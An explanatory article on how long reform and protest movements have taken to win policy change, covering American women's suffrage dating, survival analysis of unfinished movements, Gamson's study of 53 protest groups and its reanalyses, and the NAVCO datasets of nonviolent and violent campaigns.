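# How long historical reform and protest movements took to win policy change

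## What counts as the start of a movement and what counts as success

Reform and protest movements are sustained collective efforts by people with little institutional power to change a policy or a society. Some have won the law they wanted within months, while others have waited more than half a century. How long a given movement took depends partly on which events mark its start and end, and historians choose different ones. The wait matters because a slow remedy may arrive after the harm has become hard to undo, as some people now worry could happen with artificial intelligence (AI).

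Sociologists use "movement" more narrowly than most people do. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, a research review by Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), defines political movements as actors and organizations that try to correct a lack of power, and to change society through the state, by mobilizing ordinary citizens for sustained political action. Lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences count as movement activity, as marches do. The definition excludes chambers of commerce, whose members already have a secure place in politics; public opinion, which can change policy by itself; and riots, which do not last. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, also distinguishes movements from riots, using political scientist Sidney Tarrow's definition of a movement as a sustained challenge to powerholders on behalf of a disadvantaged population.

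A movement usually contains many organizations. The sociologist William Gamson used the term "challenging group" for a single organization that mobilizes outsiders against an opponent it wants to change. A campaign is a connected series of mass actions towards one political goal, and researchers count campaigns in datasets of uprisings against governments. Movements, organizations and campaigns can differ greatly in length even when they precede the same victory. The American movement for women's suffrage ran from the 1840s to 1920, the National American Woman Suffrage Association worked for the vote from 1890 to 1920, and a rival organization picketed the White House for about two years. Comparing the duration of a movement with that of a campaign is therefore misleading.

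### Choosing a start and an end

How long a movement took depends on which event is counted as its start, so a duration means little unless that event is stated. The first recorded grievance is the earliest possible start and the least useful. In 1648 Margaret Brent, a landowner, demanded a vote in Maryland's colonial assembly, according to the National Park Service's *US Women's Suffrage Timeline 1648 to 2016*. If the count starts with Brent, American women's suffrage took 272 years, though nobody was organizing for it during most of that time.

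The first organization is a better marker of a movement's start, though small societies are often short-lived and many leave no records. The first national body is easier to find and to compare across movements. The first mass action comes latest, and counting from it makes a movement look faster than it was, because it leaves out the years spent recruiting members, raising money and losing early votes.

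End dates raise a similar problem. Amenta and colleagues divide the making of a law into four stages: agenda setting, when the issue comes before the legislature; content, when drafters settle what the bill provides; passage; and implementation, when officials put the law into effect. A historian could use any of these stages as the end date, and decades can separate the first from the last. The review found that protest has its greatest effect on the agenda. *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time* (King, Cornwall and Dahlin, 2005) found the same pattern in state legislatures. Lawmakers responded to suffragists by taking up suffrage bills, but differences in the suffragists' tactics and organization mattered less once a bill came to a vote. Studies that count reaching the agenda as success will therefore tend to report quick results and strong movements.

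Gamson counted two kinds of success, acceptance by the opponent and new advantages for the people a group speaks for, and he judged the second by whether the group had mainly achieved its goals. Amenta and colleagues think this test works well for a movement with one large aim, such as the vote or a ban on alcohol, but badly for others. A movement with a sweeping program can miss its stated goals and still win a great deal for its constituents, while another can get exactly what it asked for and change almost nothing. A movement can also provoke repression, which is worse than winning nothing. For these reasons, many researchers have replaced the idea of success with that of collective benefits. These are gains that go to a whole group, such as a pension law or a more respectful official name for a minority, and members who took no part can't easily be excluded from them.

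The two standards give very different results for the Townsend Plan, an American pension movement of the 1930s. Its leaders wanted $200 a month for the elderly, and almost a million people joined in 1934. Congress never enacted the plan, so the movement failed by the standard of its stated goals. But in 1935 the Roosevelt administration secured the Social Security Act. Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, treats the act as a collective benefit that the government granted in response to the movement's cause. By that standard, success took about a year.

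The benefit standard is fairer to movements, but it makes success harder to date, because small gains are frequent and any of them could count as success. A workable compromise is to require a datable event but not complete victory. Policy success then means the enactment of a law, ruling or amendment that gives the movement a substantial part of what it sought. Enforcement has a separate date, and time to success is the number of years from emergence to policy success.

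### The suffrage clock

Even American women's suffrage, a movement with one central aim that was eventually met by a constitutional amendment, has several defensible start dates and possible end dates. The usual starting point is the 1848 women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York. Other defensible starts are 1869, when the movement split over the amendments that followed the Civil War and the two sides founded the first national suffrage associations; 1890, when those associations merged; and 1908, when New Yorkers held the country's first suffrage march. The table gives the years from each start to four possible ends.

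| Clock starts | Amendment reaches the Senate, 1878 | Congress passes it, 1919 | Ratification, 1920 | Voting Rights Act, 1965 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seneca Falls, 1848 | 30 | 71 | 72 | 117 |
| First national associations, 1869 | 9 | 50 | 51 | 96 |
| Merger of the associations, 1890 | n/a | 29 | 30 | 75 |
| First suffrage march, 1908 | n/a | 11 | 12 | 57 |

Even with the end fixed at ratification, the wait is anything from 12 years to 72.

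The familiar figure of 72 years counts from Seneca Falls, a starting point that the movement's own leaders promoted. Six women had already petitioned New York's constitutional convention for equal political rights in 1846. The historian Lisa Tetrault argues that Elizabeth Cady Stanton, Susan B. Anthony and their circle built up the story of Seneca Falls as the origin only later in the century, partly to secure their leadership against rivals, according to a 2014 Carnegie Mellon University press release on her book. Two other leaders, Catt and Shuler, counted 52 years in *The Woman's Hour that Never Came*. They started in 1868, when the Fourteenth Amendment put the word "male" in the Constitution, which made Congress responsible for the wait.

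The 51-year figure is probably the best one for comparison with other movements, since most large movements have a national body with a founding date. The 72-year figure is a better measure of how long organized women had been asking for the vote.

The end dates deserve as much suspicion as the start dates. According to Barber's *Woman's Suffrage History Timeline*, Senator Aaron Sargent introduced the suffrage amendment in 1878, and its wording was the same when it passed both houses in 1919. The amendment was therefore on the agenda with its content settled by 1878, but passage took another 41 years. The Senate defeated it in its first vote in 1887. The House defeated it by 204 votes to 174 in 1915, then passed it in 1918, when the Senate fell two votes short. After both houses passed it in 1919, the states took little more than a year to ratify it.

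Many women could vote before the Nineteenth Amendment. Wyoming Territory gave women full voting rights in 1869, and McCammon, Campbell and colleagues (2001) counted 29 states in which suffragists had won significant voting rights before the amendment. State barriers limited Black women's use of the right until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, as Moehling and Thomasson (2020) point out in *Votes For Women*. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1884 that Native Americans could not vote even if they owned property and paid taxes, and many states kept them from voting after Congress made them citizens in 1924. The single figure for the movement is based on the amendment's enactment date, so it describes neither a white woman in Wyoming, who waited 21 years from Seneca Falls, nor the many Black women in the South who waited 117.

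A movement's aims can also change. In 1866 suffragists and abolitionists formed the American Equal Rights Association to demand the vote for everyone, regardless of race or sex. Three years later the alliance broke up over whether Black men should get the vote first. If success means achieving the 1866 goal, 1920 is too early an end date. Giugni (2008), in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, lists such changes in goals among the standard difficulties of this research, along with choosing a time frame.

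### Whether the movement caused the win

The time between a movement's start and a policy change doesn't show whether the movement caused the change. To show that a movement won a benefit, a researcher has to show that the benefit would not have appeared without it, and Giugni calls this the principal difficulty in the field.

Two of Giugni's examples, one small and one large, show how hard it is to tell whether protest caused a change. In the summer of 1995 the oil company Shell announced that it would destroy the Brent Spar, a disused installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, sales dropped within days, and Shell gave up the plan within weeks. The boycott seems the clear cause, but Giugni does not rule out that a third party, perhaps a politician, persuaded the company. In East Germany, a demonstration in Leipzig in January 1989 drew 150 to 200 people. From mid-October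 the weekly marches drew between 110,000 and 450,000, and the regime fell. But Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union and divisions in the alliance of Communist states had changed what protest could achieve, and without them the crowds might never have grown so large.

Sometimes a third factor produces both the movement and the reform. Suh describes a study of American women's movements between 1956 and 1979 by Sarah Soule and colleagues. It tested the common belief that the movements had increased support for women's issues in Congress, and found the link was spurious. More women were taking paid work, which both helped the movements and improved women's position.

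The rival explanation for women's suffrage is party advantage. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, argues that where some men could already vote, politicians extended the vote to women when they faced real competition and expected women to support their party. Teele still considers the movement essential, because politicians could learn from it how women were likely to vote and use its organization to get them to the polls. But a few countries, including Turkey, enfranchised women without a large local campaign.

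Catt and Shuler gave a compatible account, even though they had every reason to credit their own side. They counted 480 campaigns between 1870 and 1910 to persuade legislatures to put suffrage to the voters. These produced 17 referenda and two victories, in Colorado and Idaho. In both states, the party organizations had broken apart and each faction endorsed the measure. Catt and Shuler were partisans with grievances against the parties, so their account of the motives deserves some skepticism, but their count of referenda is harder to dismiss.

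If this is roughly right, movements spent much of the time before success waiting for an opening. A movement founded 20 years later might have won at about the same date, or it might have been too weak to use the opening when it came. Dates alone are not enough to tell which is true, and statistical tests of the question need much more information.

### Movements that have not won

All the durations so far come from movements that won, and judging from these alone is survivorship bias. The error is easy to make because winning movements leave museums and timelines behind. Research also favors famous movements. Amenta and colleagues looked at 54 analyses of movements in leading sociology journals from 2001 to 2009, and 31 concerned five very prominent American movement families. Weak or no influence was found in 3 of the 24 analyses of labor, Black civil rights and feminism, compared with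 weak, absent or negative influence in 13 of the 30 analyses of all other movements.

Leaving out movements that have not won makes the wait for success look shorter. Suppose that ten movements emerge. Five win, after 5, 10, 15, 30 and 50 years. The other five have still not won when observation stops after 12, 20, 40, 60 and 60 years, and some of them may never win. The average wait among the winners alone is 22 years.

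Statisticians call the five unfinished cases censored, meaning that their full waiting times are unknown but longer than the time observed. The average of 22 leaves out this information. Counting the five as if they had won on their last day of observation gives an average of 30.2 years, which is still too low.

The standard remedy is a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958 for medical and similar data. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, set it out step by step for patients, and the arithmetic is the same for movements. At each date on which some movement wins, take the number of movements still under observation and still waiting just before that date. Work out the fraction of them that did not win. Then multiply together all the fractions up to that point:

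share still waiting = product of (1 − wins ÷ movements at risk)

A movement is censored if observation of it stops before it wins. It counts as at risk, meaning it could still win, until that point and then drops out of the count without being recorded as a win.

| Years since emergence | Movements at risk | Wins | Fraction that did not win | Share still waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
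| 10 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 15 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 55% |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 37% |

At 15 years, only seven movements are still at risk, because two have won and one left observation at year 12. The share still waiting first falls below half at 50 years, so the estimated median wait is 50 years. The median among the winners alone is 15 years. The area under the curve gives a mean wait of about 38 years when waits are counted only up to year 60. The true mean must be higher, because more than a third of the movements are still waiting when the record ends. If more than half were still waiting then, there would be no estimated median, as D'Arrigo and colleagues illustrate with one group of glaucoma patients.

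The method assumes that censored cases have the same prospects as those that remain. This is reasonable if the movements censored at 12, 20 and 40 years are simply young. If they disbanded because they had given up hope, the assumption is false and the estimate is too optimistic. If those three could never have won, five of the ten would be without a victory at 60 years, and the share still waiting would be 50% rather than 37%. The method also assumes that early and late entrants face the same odds, which is a strong assumption for movements that began under different constitutions or before the telegraph.

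The fractions in the table rest on a quantity called the hazard, the chance of winning in the next period for a movement that has not won yet. The simplest model keeps the hazard the same every year. If a fixed fraction of the remaining movements wins in each short interval, the number remaining shrinks in proportion to itself, which gives an exponential curve:

share still waiting = exp(−hazard × years)

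The estimated hazard is the number of wins divided by the total years of waiting, including the years of movements that have not won. In the example, that is 5 ÷ 302, or about 1.7% a year. The median wait is then 0.693 ÷ hazard, about 42 years, and the mean is 1 ÷ hazard, about 60 years. Using only the winners' years would raise the hazard to 4.5% and give the earlier mean of 22 years. On these invented figures, ignoring the unfinished cases makes movements look nearly three times as fast as they are.

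A constant hazard implies that a movement in its fiftieth year has the same chance of winning next year as one in its first. Real movements can depart far from this baseline. By Catt and Shuler's count, suffragists won two referenda in the forty years before 1910. Between 1910 and 1918, according to the National Park Service timeline, voters in eleven states approved full suffrage. The rise was not smooth. In Oregon, suffrage lost with 48% of the vote in 1900, 44% in 1906, 36% in 1908 and 37% in 1910, then won with 52% in 1912.

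## The careers of 53 American protest groups, 1800–1945

A fair estimate of how long movements take requires a sample that includes failed movements, and such samples are rare. Kolb notes in *Protest and Opportunities* that scholars have written extensive case studies of successful movements but very few of failed ones. Comparative research on anti-nuclear protest likewise covers France, Germany and the United States, where protests were strong, much more often than Belgium, Canada or Japan, where they were weak.

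The best-known exception is William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975; second edition 1990), which followed 53 challenging groups active in the United States between 1800 and 1945. According to Fuller, Gamson chose them at random from hundreds, so failed groups were as likely to be included as successful ones.

The sample could only include groups that somebody had recorded, though. Gamson relied on secondary sources wherever he could, as he explained in Williams, Gamson and Tilly (1981), *Three Perspectives on Three Books*. Historians are more likely to write about a group that achieved something, or at least attracted a lot of attention, than about one that met for a year and dissolved. Short-lived failures are therefore probably underrepresented, and the true success rate was probably lower than Gamson found.

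*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) describes Gamson's book as basically a critique of pluralism, the theory that many groups share power in America and that newcomers can get a hearing if they organize. Gamson mainly wanted to know which outsiders gained access to power and what had helped them, and he treated how many years they had waited as a secondary question.

### Four outcomes

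For each group, Gamson judged whether its opponent had come to accept it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests, and whether the people it spoke for had gained new advantages during the challenge or its aftermath. Combining the two judgments gives four outcomes. A union that wins both recognition and a raise has received a full response. The outcome is co-optation if the employer consults the union's leaders but pays the same wages, preemption if it raises wages but still refuses to deal with the union, and collapse if the union gets neither.

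| | New advantages | No new advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted by the opponent | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| Not accepted | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

The success rate depends on how success is defined. Of the 53 groups, 26 won new advantages (49%, the figure Fuller gives), and opponents accepted 25 (47%). Only 38% of the groups achieved both, while 58% achieved at least one.

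For a history of policy, new advantages are a better test than acceptance, since a group can win acceptance without changing any law. But Gamson counted a raise from a private employer as a new advantage too, and it could count as much as an act of Congress, so the 49% figure does not measure how often groups won policy change.

Giugni notes that Gamson made little use of the four categories after defining them, and mostly analyzed acceptance and new advantages separately. This is unfortunate, because preemption is the hardest outcome to handle when measuring how long a movement took to succeed. The Townsend Plan comes close to preemption, since the elderly got Social Security instead of the pension the movement had asked for. A government in that position has good reason to deny that the protesters influenced it, and a researcher must decide whether a concession that weakened a movement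 was also its victory.

Gamson considered a challenge over when the group dissolved, stopped mobilizing people, or won acceptance from its main opponent. These rules suit a study of how groups fare, but they make the length of a challenge a poor measure of time to success. A group may keep up a challenge for years and still fail. An employer may recognize a union years before agreeing to a good contract. A legislature may pass a group's bill after the group has disbanded, which is why Gamson also looked at the aftermath.

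### What Gamson found

Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. Groups also did better if they offered selective incentives, which are benefits that only members can get, such as cheap insurance. Successful groups tended to be centralized and bureaucratic, and to avoid splitting into factions.

The most famous result concerns violence. Fewer than 30% of the groups had violent clashes. Those that were passive victims of attacks by the authorities or hostile outsiders all failed, while those that fought actively did slightly better than average. Many readers concluded that violence works, and Gamson complained in Williams and colleagues that they had missed the argument. He thought groups turned violent out of impatience, when they were confident and gaining strength, rather than out of despair.

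If Gamson is right, violence is partly a sign that a group already expects to win, so its association with success is little evidence of whether fighting brings victory sooner. At most 15 groups had any violence to analyze, which is hardly enough to settle the question. Studies of strikes disagree. Giugni reports that Taft and Ross found violence almost always harmful to American unions and that Snyder and Kelly found violent strikes less successful in Italy, but that Shorter and Tilly found them more successful in France.

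Gamson found that the period in which a group was active made little difference to its fate, though political crises seemed to have an effect. His findings do not show how long groups took to succeed on average. Several critics, including the political scientist Ted Gurr, faulted the study's design for being static and for neglecting variables related to time.

An average time to success would be misleading because 27 of the 53 groups gained no new advantages and so have no such time to measure. The average would cover only the 26 successful groups, repeating the error of judging how long movements take from winners alone.

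Treating collapsed groups as censored cases would not fix the calculation either, because a group that has collapsed can't win later, even if someone else wins for the same people.

### Goldstone's reanalysis

Gamson included his complete data in the book, so other researchers could test his conclusions. The sociologist Jack Goldstone published the most damaging test in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1980. According to Giugni, Goldstone found that organization and tactics had no effect on whether or when groups succeeded. Success depended instead on the arrival of a broad national crisis, such as a major war or a depression, that strained the whole political system.

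Goldstone first objected to how Gamson had classified outcomes and chosen the units of analysis, and he proposed changes to the coding. He also treated separately the groups that wanted to displace their opponents. A union can win a contract while its employer stays in business, but a revolutionary party can win only if the government loses power, so the government will fight harder than the employer.

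Counting groups with modest aims together with groups that want to displace their opponents can make centralized organization look effective when it isn't. In a hypothetical set of 50 groups, 25 are centralized, of which 20 have modest aims and five want displacement. Of the 25 that are not centralized, eight have modest aims and 17 want displacement. If three-quarters of the modest groups win, whatever their structure, and all the displacing groups lose, then 15 centralized groups win and only six of the others do, even though centralization made no difference.

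| | Modest aims | Displacement aims | Winners | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centralized | 20 | 5 | 15 | 60% |
| Not centralized | 8 | 17 | 6 | 24% |

Centralized groups win more than twice as often in this invented example, even though centralization has no effect on winning. Gamson's tables mostly compared one characteristic at a time with success, so they could produce this kind of error.

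Goldstone then analyzed timing with a stochastic model, which treats the date of success as partly a matter of chance. Chance alone can produce very large differences in waiting time between equally capable groups. If each has a 5% chance of winning every year, about a tenth will have won after two years and half after 14, while a tenth will still be waiting after 45. To show that organization speeds up success, a researcher has to find that well-organized groups win at a faster rate than the rest, and Goldstone found no such difference.

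The suffrage record left open whether a movement founded 20 years later would have won at about the same date. If crises decide when groups win, it often would have. For example, if one group was founded 25 years before a depression and another two years before it, and both won in the depression's third year, the older group would have taken 28 years and the younger one five. That difference would reflect only when the groups were founded. Goldstone concluded that sociologists should replace the resource mobilization model, which explains success by a group's organization and resources, with one built around national crises.

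### How much the crisis finding can bear

Goldstone's result has two parts, and they are not equally secure. The claim that organization has no effect on timing is a negative finding from a small sample. Take the 26 groups that won new advantages by Gamson's coding, and suppose that half were centralized and half were not. Assume also that each kind of group had a constant chance of winning per year. For a conventional statistical test to rule out luck, the faster kind would need to win at more than about twice the rate of the slower:

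smallest convincing ratio ≈ exp(1.96 × √(1/13 + 1/13)) ≈ 2.2

Centralized groups could have won 50% faster than the others, a difference that would matter a great deal to their members, and a test of this sort would probably have missed it. Goldstone's changes to the coding would alter the exact figure, but a sample of 53 groups would still be small. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that organization had an enormous effect on speed, but it doesn't show that organization had no effect.

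The positive claim about crises is more persuasive, partly because Gamson had also seen signs of it. But the United States had only a handful of national crises between 1800 and 1945. If ten groups won during the same depression, their successes would not be independent evidence, because whatever was peculiar to that depression would affect all ten. The finding also depends on which years are counted as crisis years, and a crisis is easier to recognize when one already knows that major reforms followed it.

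Organization could matter even if crises determine when groups win, because it could help a group survive until a crisis comes. A group that splits or runs out of money before then will miss its chance. Among the groups that survive, the better organized might win no sooner than the others, and a researcher who looked only at when they won would wrongly conclude that organization was useless. This explanation would reconcile much of Gamson with much of Goldstone, but nobody can confirm it from the dates of success alone.

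### Gamson's reply and the other reanalyses

Gamson replied to Goldstone in the same journal. Looking back on the exchange in Williams and colleagues, he cast himself as the broader scholar and Goldstone as a technician who had missed the point by losing sight of the theoretical argument and the concrete historical cases. Gamson enjoyed the irony, since he had admitted that he "ripped each from its historical context" to make the 53 groups comparable, and historians had largely ignored the book. His reply has some force on the coding, because judging whether a group got what it wanted requires knowing its history. But an appeal to theory and cases does not by itself answer Goldstone's result about timing.

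Other researchers have reanalyzed the same data with more elaborate statistics, and they mostly side with Gamson. Steedly and Foley (1979) published their analysis, *The success of protest groups*, before Goldstone's and later joined the debate. They weighed many characteristics at once, which addressed the main weakness of Gamson's tables. Groups that threatened to replace or destroy established groups usually failed, while groups with many strong alliances did better than those that had no allies. The absence of factions was next in importance, followed by specific and limited goals and then by a willingness to use sanctions. Whether a group had used violence added little to the predictions, because established groups reacted to violence unpredictably.

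Steedly and Foley's equations accounted for most of the variation in how far groups succeeded, but with 53 cases and a long list of possible explanations, some combination will usually fit well. Applying the equations to a new set of groups would be a better test.

In 1981, Mirowsky and Ross asked whether the protesters, third parties who might support or restrain them, or the situation controlled success. According to Giugni, they found that the protesters' characteristics mattered most, especially their beliefs and goals, and they broadly agreed with Gamson. Frey, Dietz and Kalof gave the coding dispute more weight, and in 1992 they ran their analysis on Gamson's original data, on a version with Goldstone's changes, and on a third version with changes of their own. They stressed two advantages, not seeking to displace the opponent and avoiding factions. They also accepted some of Goldstone's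 points and called for a model that combined strategy with structural constraints.

The most solid finding these studies agree on concerns displacement, but it does little to support either side. Displacement is about what a group wanted, which is hardly a matter of organization or tactics, and a group cannot give up the aim of replacing its opponent without becoming a different group. Factionalism is more clearly an internal matter, and Fuller treats its effect as one of the clear findings of this research. However, failure could cause factionalism instead, since people who are losing tend to quarrel about why.

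These three reanalyses set out to explain whether a group succeeded, or how fully, rather than how long success took. Goldstone's claim about timing could therefore be right even if he was wrong to dismiss organization altogether.

### Groups that were not independent, and groups that were not movements

Better statistical methods cannot fix every weakness in the sample. In a 1978 review essay, the sociologist Morris Zelditch questioned whether the 53 cases were independent, as standard tests assume, because one group's success might depend on another's fate. If one group's victory frightened employers into settling with the next, the sample contains less information than 53 independent cases would.

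Trade unions made up a large part of the sample, as Goldstone and Zelditch both objected. Unions in different industries can benefit from the same change in the law, so a single statute could appear in the data as several victories at nearly the same date. This would make success look more common than it was and, if the statute passed during a crisis, would make the effect of crises look stronger. Unions also bargain with employers, who can concede faster than a legislature can pass a bill, so the dates of union victories may be a poor guide to how long legislation takes.

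Zelditch also complained that Gamson had not separated mobilization by outsiders from mobilization by people who already had a secure place in politics. A group may win because a party or a church takes up its cause, but a study of the group's own structure and tactics will credit the group.

The most serious limit of Gamson's data for measuring the length of movements is that the units are organizations. Reformers often abandon one organization and found another, or merge two rival ones, and the count of years restarts each time. A sample of suffrage organizations might include one of the associations founded in 1869, which never won the amendment, or their merged successor, which won it in 30 years, but no single organization's record would show the 51 years the movement waited.

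## Datasets of campaigns against governments

Counting campaigns instead of organizations avoids part of this difficulty, because a campaign can continue while the groups inside it merge, split or change their names. The best-known dataset is the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes project (NAVCO), which grew out of work by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Its campaigns tried to topple a regime, expel an occupier or secede from a state, and the successful unarmed ones usually won quickly. *A long walk to freedom?* (Williamson, 2018) notes that the protests that overthrew governments in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2000 and 2005 each lasted no more than a few months. American suffragists, by contrast, took 51 years to win the vote after founding their first national associations. Much of this gap comes from how NAVCO dates campaigns and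 what those campaigns demanded.

### What counts as a campaign

In *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) say that a campaign, unlike a riot, has recognizable leaders and often a name. Their original dataset, NAVCO 1.0, contains 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They took the violent campaigns mainly from existing databases of civil wars and insurgencies. To find the nonviolent ones, they searched the scholarly literature, checked the results against other sources and asked experts which campaigns were missing.

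Later versions follow each campaign year by year. *Unpacking nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Lewis, 2013) introduced version 2.0, which covers 250 campaigns between 1945 and 2006. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) introduced version 2.1, which corrected errors, added cases such as the Arab uprisings and extended coverage to 2013, bringing the total to 389 campaigns.

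In the yearly data, a campaign begins when a series of coordinated actions with at least 1,000 participants takes place within a year. It ends when it achieves its objectives or when its largest events draw fewer than 1,000 people.

Chenoweth and Stephan count a campaign as a full success if it achieved all its stated goals within a year of its peak of activity, and did so as a result of its own actions. The Greek resistance to the Nazi occupation does not qualify, because the Germans withdrew as a result of the Allied victory. Williamson also counts significant concessions as success, because NAVCO's coders had trouble telling them from complete victories.

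These rules tend to make durations short. If a government concedes three years after the protests end, the campaign counts as a failure. A movement that goes quiet and returns a decade later counts as two campaigns. Chenoweth explained in the Peace Magazine interview *Civil Resistance Beats Violence* that when violence became a campaign's main method, the coders recorded a failed nonviolent campaign followed by a new violent one.

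### How long campaigns last and how soon they win

The average nonviolent campaign lasts three and a half years and the average armed one lasts nine, according to figures from Stephan and Chenoweth that the United States Institute of Peace reported after a forum where Stephan spoke. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) gives nearly the same ratio, with violent uprisings lasting about two and a half times as long as nonviolent ones.

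These averages describe how long campaigns lasted, whether they won or lost. Gates and colleagues note that brutal repression or widespread defection among the security forces can end a nonviolent campaign quickly, so the low nonviolent average partly reflects quick defeats. A few very long wars also raise the armed average, so the median armed campaign is probably shorter than nine years. The Karen rebellion in Burma, for example, has 59 yearly entries in version 2.0, according to *Selection from the NAVCO dataset v. 2.0*, a guide based on the dataset's codebook.

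In a 2025 article in *Peace and Change*, Ilker Kalin and colleagues studied how long campaigns took to succeed, using 381 campaigns between 1945 and 2013. According to Stockholm University's *Nonviolent movements not only win — they win faster*, 30% of nonviolent campaigns achieved their objectives within a year of launch and 51% within three years, compared with 9% and 13% of violent campaigns. The median time to success for nonviolent campaigns was therefore just under three years.

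If nonviolent campaigns had kept the same 30% chance every year, more of them would have won by the third:

share that has won = 1 − (1 − 0.30)³ = 1 − 0.343 ≈ 66%

The reported 51% is well below that, so the yearly chance of success seems to fall. A rise from 30% to 51% requires only a 16% chance in each of the next two years for campaigns that had not yet succeeded. The same calculation for violent campaigns gives an even sharper drop.

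| | Won within 1 year | Won within 3 years | Expected by year 3 at a constant chance | Implied yearly chance in years 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonviolent | 30% | 51% | 66% | 16% |
| Violent | 9% | 13% | 25% | 2% |

The reliability of the last column depends on how failed campaigns are counted in the shares, which the university's account does not explain. If each share is the number of winners divided by the number of all campaigns, some of the 70% that had not won after a year would already have collapsed and could not win in the second. If 29 of every 100 campaigns had collapsed by then, 41 would still have been running. For 21 of those to win over the next two years, the yearly chance of winning would have to be 30%, the same as in the first year, so the fall shown in the column would not be real.

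Kalin and colleagues may instead have used a survival method such as Kaplan-Meier, in which a collapsed campaign drops out of the count when it ends. In that case the fall is real, but 51% overstates the share of campaigns that won. This seems more likely. Stephan told the USIP forum that about 54% of nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, however long they took, and it would be odd if nearly all of those victories had come by the third year.

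### Whether campaigns weaken with age

Williamson's master's thesis at McGill University avoids this ambiguity by estimating the chance that a still-active campaign wins in a given year, treating failed and unfinished campaigns as censored. For nonviolent campaigns in version 2.0, the predicted chance was about 25% in the first year and around 10% by the tenth. For violent campaigns, it fell by less than one percentage point over the same period. The nonviolent advantage was statistically significant only until the seventh or eighth year, and only four nonviolent campaigns won after more than ten years.

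Compounded over three years, Williamson's nonviolent chances give a success rate of about 55%, close to Kalin's 51%. The violent figures are harder to reconcile, because Williamson's are almost flat and Kalin's drop steeply after the first year. Perhaps some rebels win almost at once and the rest settle into long wars. Williamson's main model assumes that time has a steady effect, so it could hide an early burst of victories, although a more flexible version gave similar results.

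Williamson offers two mechanisms for the decline among nonviolent campaigns. One is that campaigns lose participants. People are more willing to protest when they expect to win, and a long campaign has by definition failed before. Meanwhile, arrests, harassment and lost income add up. Armed groups can pay fighters and punish deserters, but nonviolent campaigns almost never do either, so their leaders can do little to stop people from staying home.

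The other mechanism is that soldiers and police become less likely to defect. A soldier who changes sides alone risks punishment if the regime survives, so each one tries to guess what the others will do. Nobody knows early in an uprising, but each confrontation without defections gives soldiers more reason to expect none in the next. About 47% of nonviolent campaigns caused defections at some point, but among the longer campaigns that caused none in their first year, only 22% did later.

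In Williamson's models, each additional year lowered the chance of mobilizing more than 100,000 people by 2.8 percentage points and the chance of major defections by 3.2 points. Defections raised the chance of success by almost 14 points in the most cautious estimate. A large membership raised it by nearly six points, though that result was not statistically significant.

Even so, a falling average chance of winning doesn't show that any single campaign grows weaker. If half of all campaigns had a constant 55% chance of winning each year and half had a constant 5% chance, 30% would win in the first year and 53% by the end of the third, almost what Kalin found. The average would fall because strong campaigns would win early, leaving mostly weak ones. The evidence on defections has the same weakness, since a campaign able to split an army may well do so early and win.

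To try to rule out the possibility that movements choose nonviolence where victory is already close, Williamson predicted each campaign's tactics from the country's fertility rate, a rough measure of gender equality, which earlier research had linked to nonviolent campaigns. The estimated decline became steeper, at about 2.5 percentage points a year, but was no longer statistically significant. The method also can't show whether campaigns that reach their eighth year were weaker from the start, because it addresses only the choice of tactics.

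Age may also help some campaigns by giving participants time to learn to work together, even as other campaigns lose members. *With age comes wisdom* (2026), an analysis of version 2.1, found that campaigns with diverse participants made more intermediate progress but had more internal conflict, which reduced their chances of final success. In campaigns that lasted several years, the conflict diminished and the benefits of diversity grew.

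### The years before the clock starts

NAVCO's starting rule leaves out much of the struggle against white rule in South Africa, for example. The African National Congress (ANC) was founded in 1912 and for four decades relied mostly on lobbying and official channels, with little result. In 1948 the National Party came to power and began to introduce the apartheid laws. NAVCO's first anti-apartheid campaign starts in 1952, when the ANC and its allies called on people to break those laws by ignoring curfews, defying segregation and burning the passbooks that Black South Africans had to carry.

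The government responded with mass arrests, and the ANC called off the defiance actions in 1953, though boycotts and strikes continued. In 1960 police killed nearly 70 people at a demonstration in Sharpeville, and the government banned the ANC, which formed an armed wing. NAVCO records the nonviolent campaign as ending in failure in 1961. A second nonviolent campaign began in 1984 and succeeded in 1994.

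| Clock starts | Years to 1994 |
| --- | --- |
| Founding of the ANC, 1912 | 82 |
| National Party victory, 1948 | 46 |
| First NAVCO campaign, 1952 | 42 |
| Second NAVCO campaign, 1984 | 10 |

The count from 1912 measures the wider struggle for Black political rights, since apartheid did not yet exist. Even the count from 1952 is more than four times NAVCO's figure for the winning campaign. The second campaign also drew on what came before it. According to Williamson, the likely reasons for its success include a larger and wiser ANC, a bargaining position strengthened by earlier guerrilla resistance, and international sanctions. The campaign's membership also grew as it aged, which is unusual.

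A revolt that takes weeks can follow years of unseen preparation. At the USIP forum, Stephan said that many Syrians had perhaps wrongly concluded from Egypt and Tunisia that theirs would be "a 25-day struggle". Manal Omar, then an official at the institute, said that change in Egypt had been building for more than a decade, and that Tunisian unions, human rights networks and religious groups had been at work since at least the 1980s.

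Kalin suggests that activists may benefit from building broad support before any visible action, because campaigns with high participation win faster. A movement that followed this advice would look faster in NAVCO even if its whole effort, from the first meetings to victory, took just as long.

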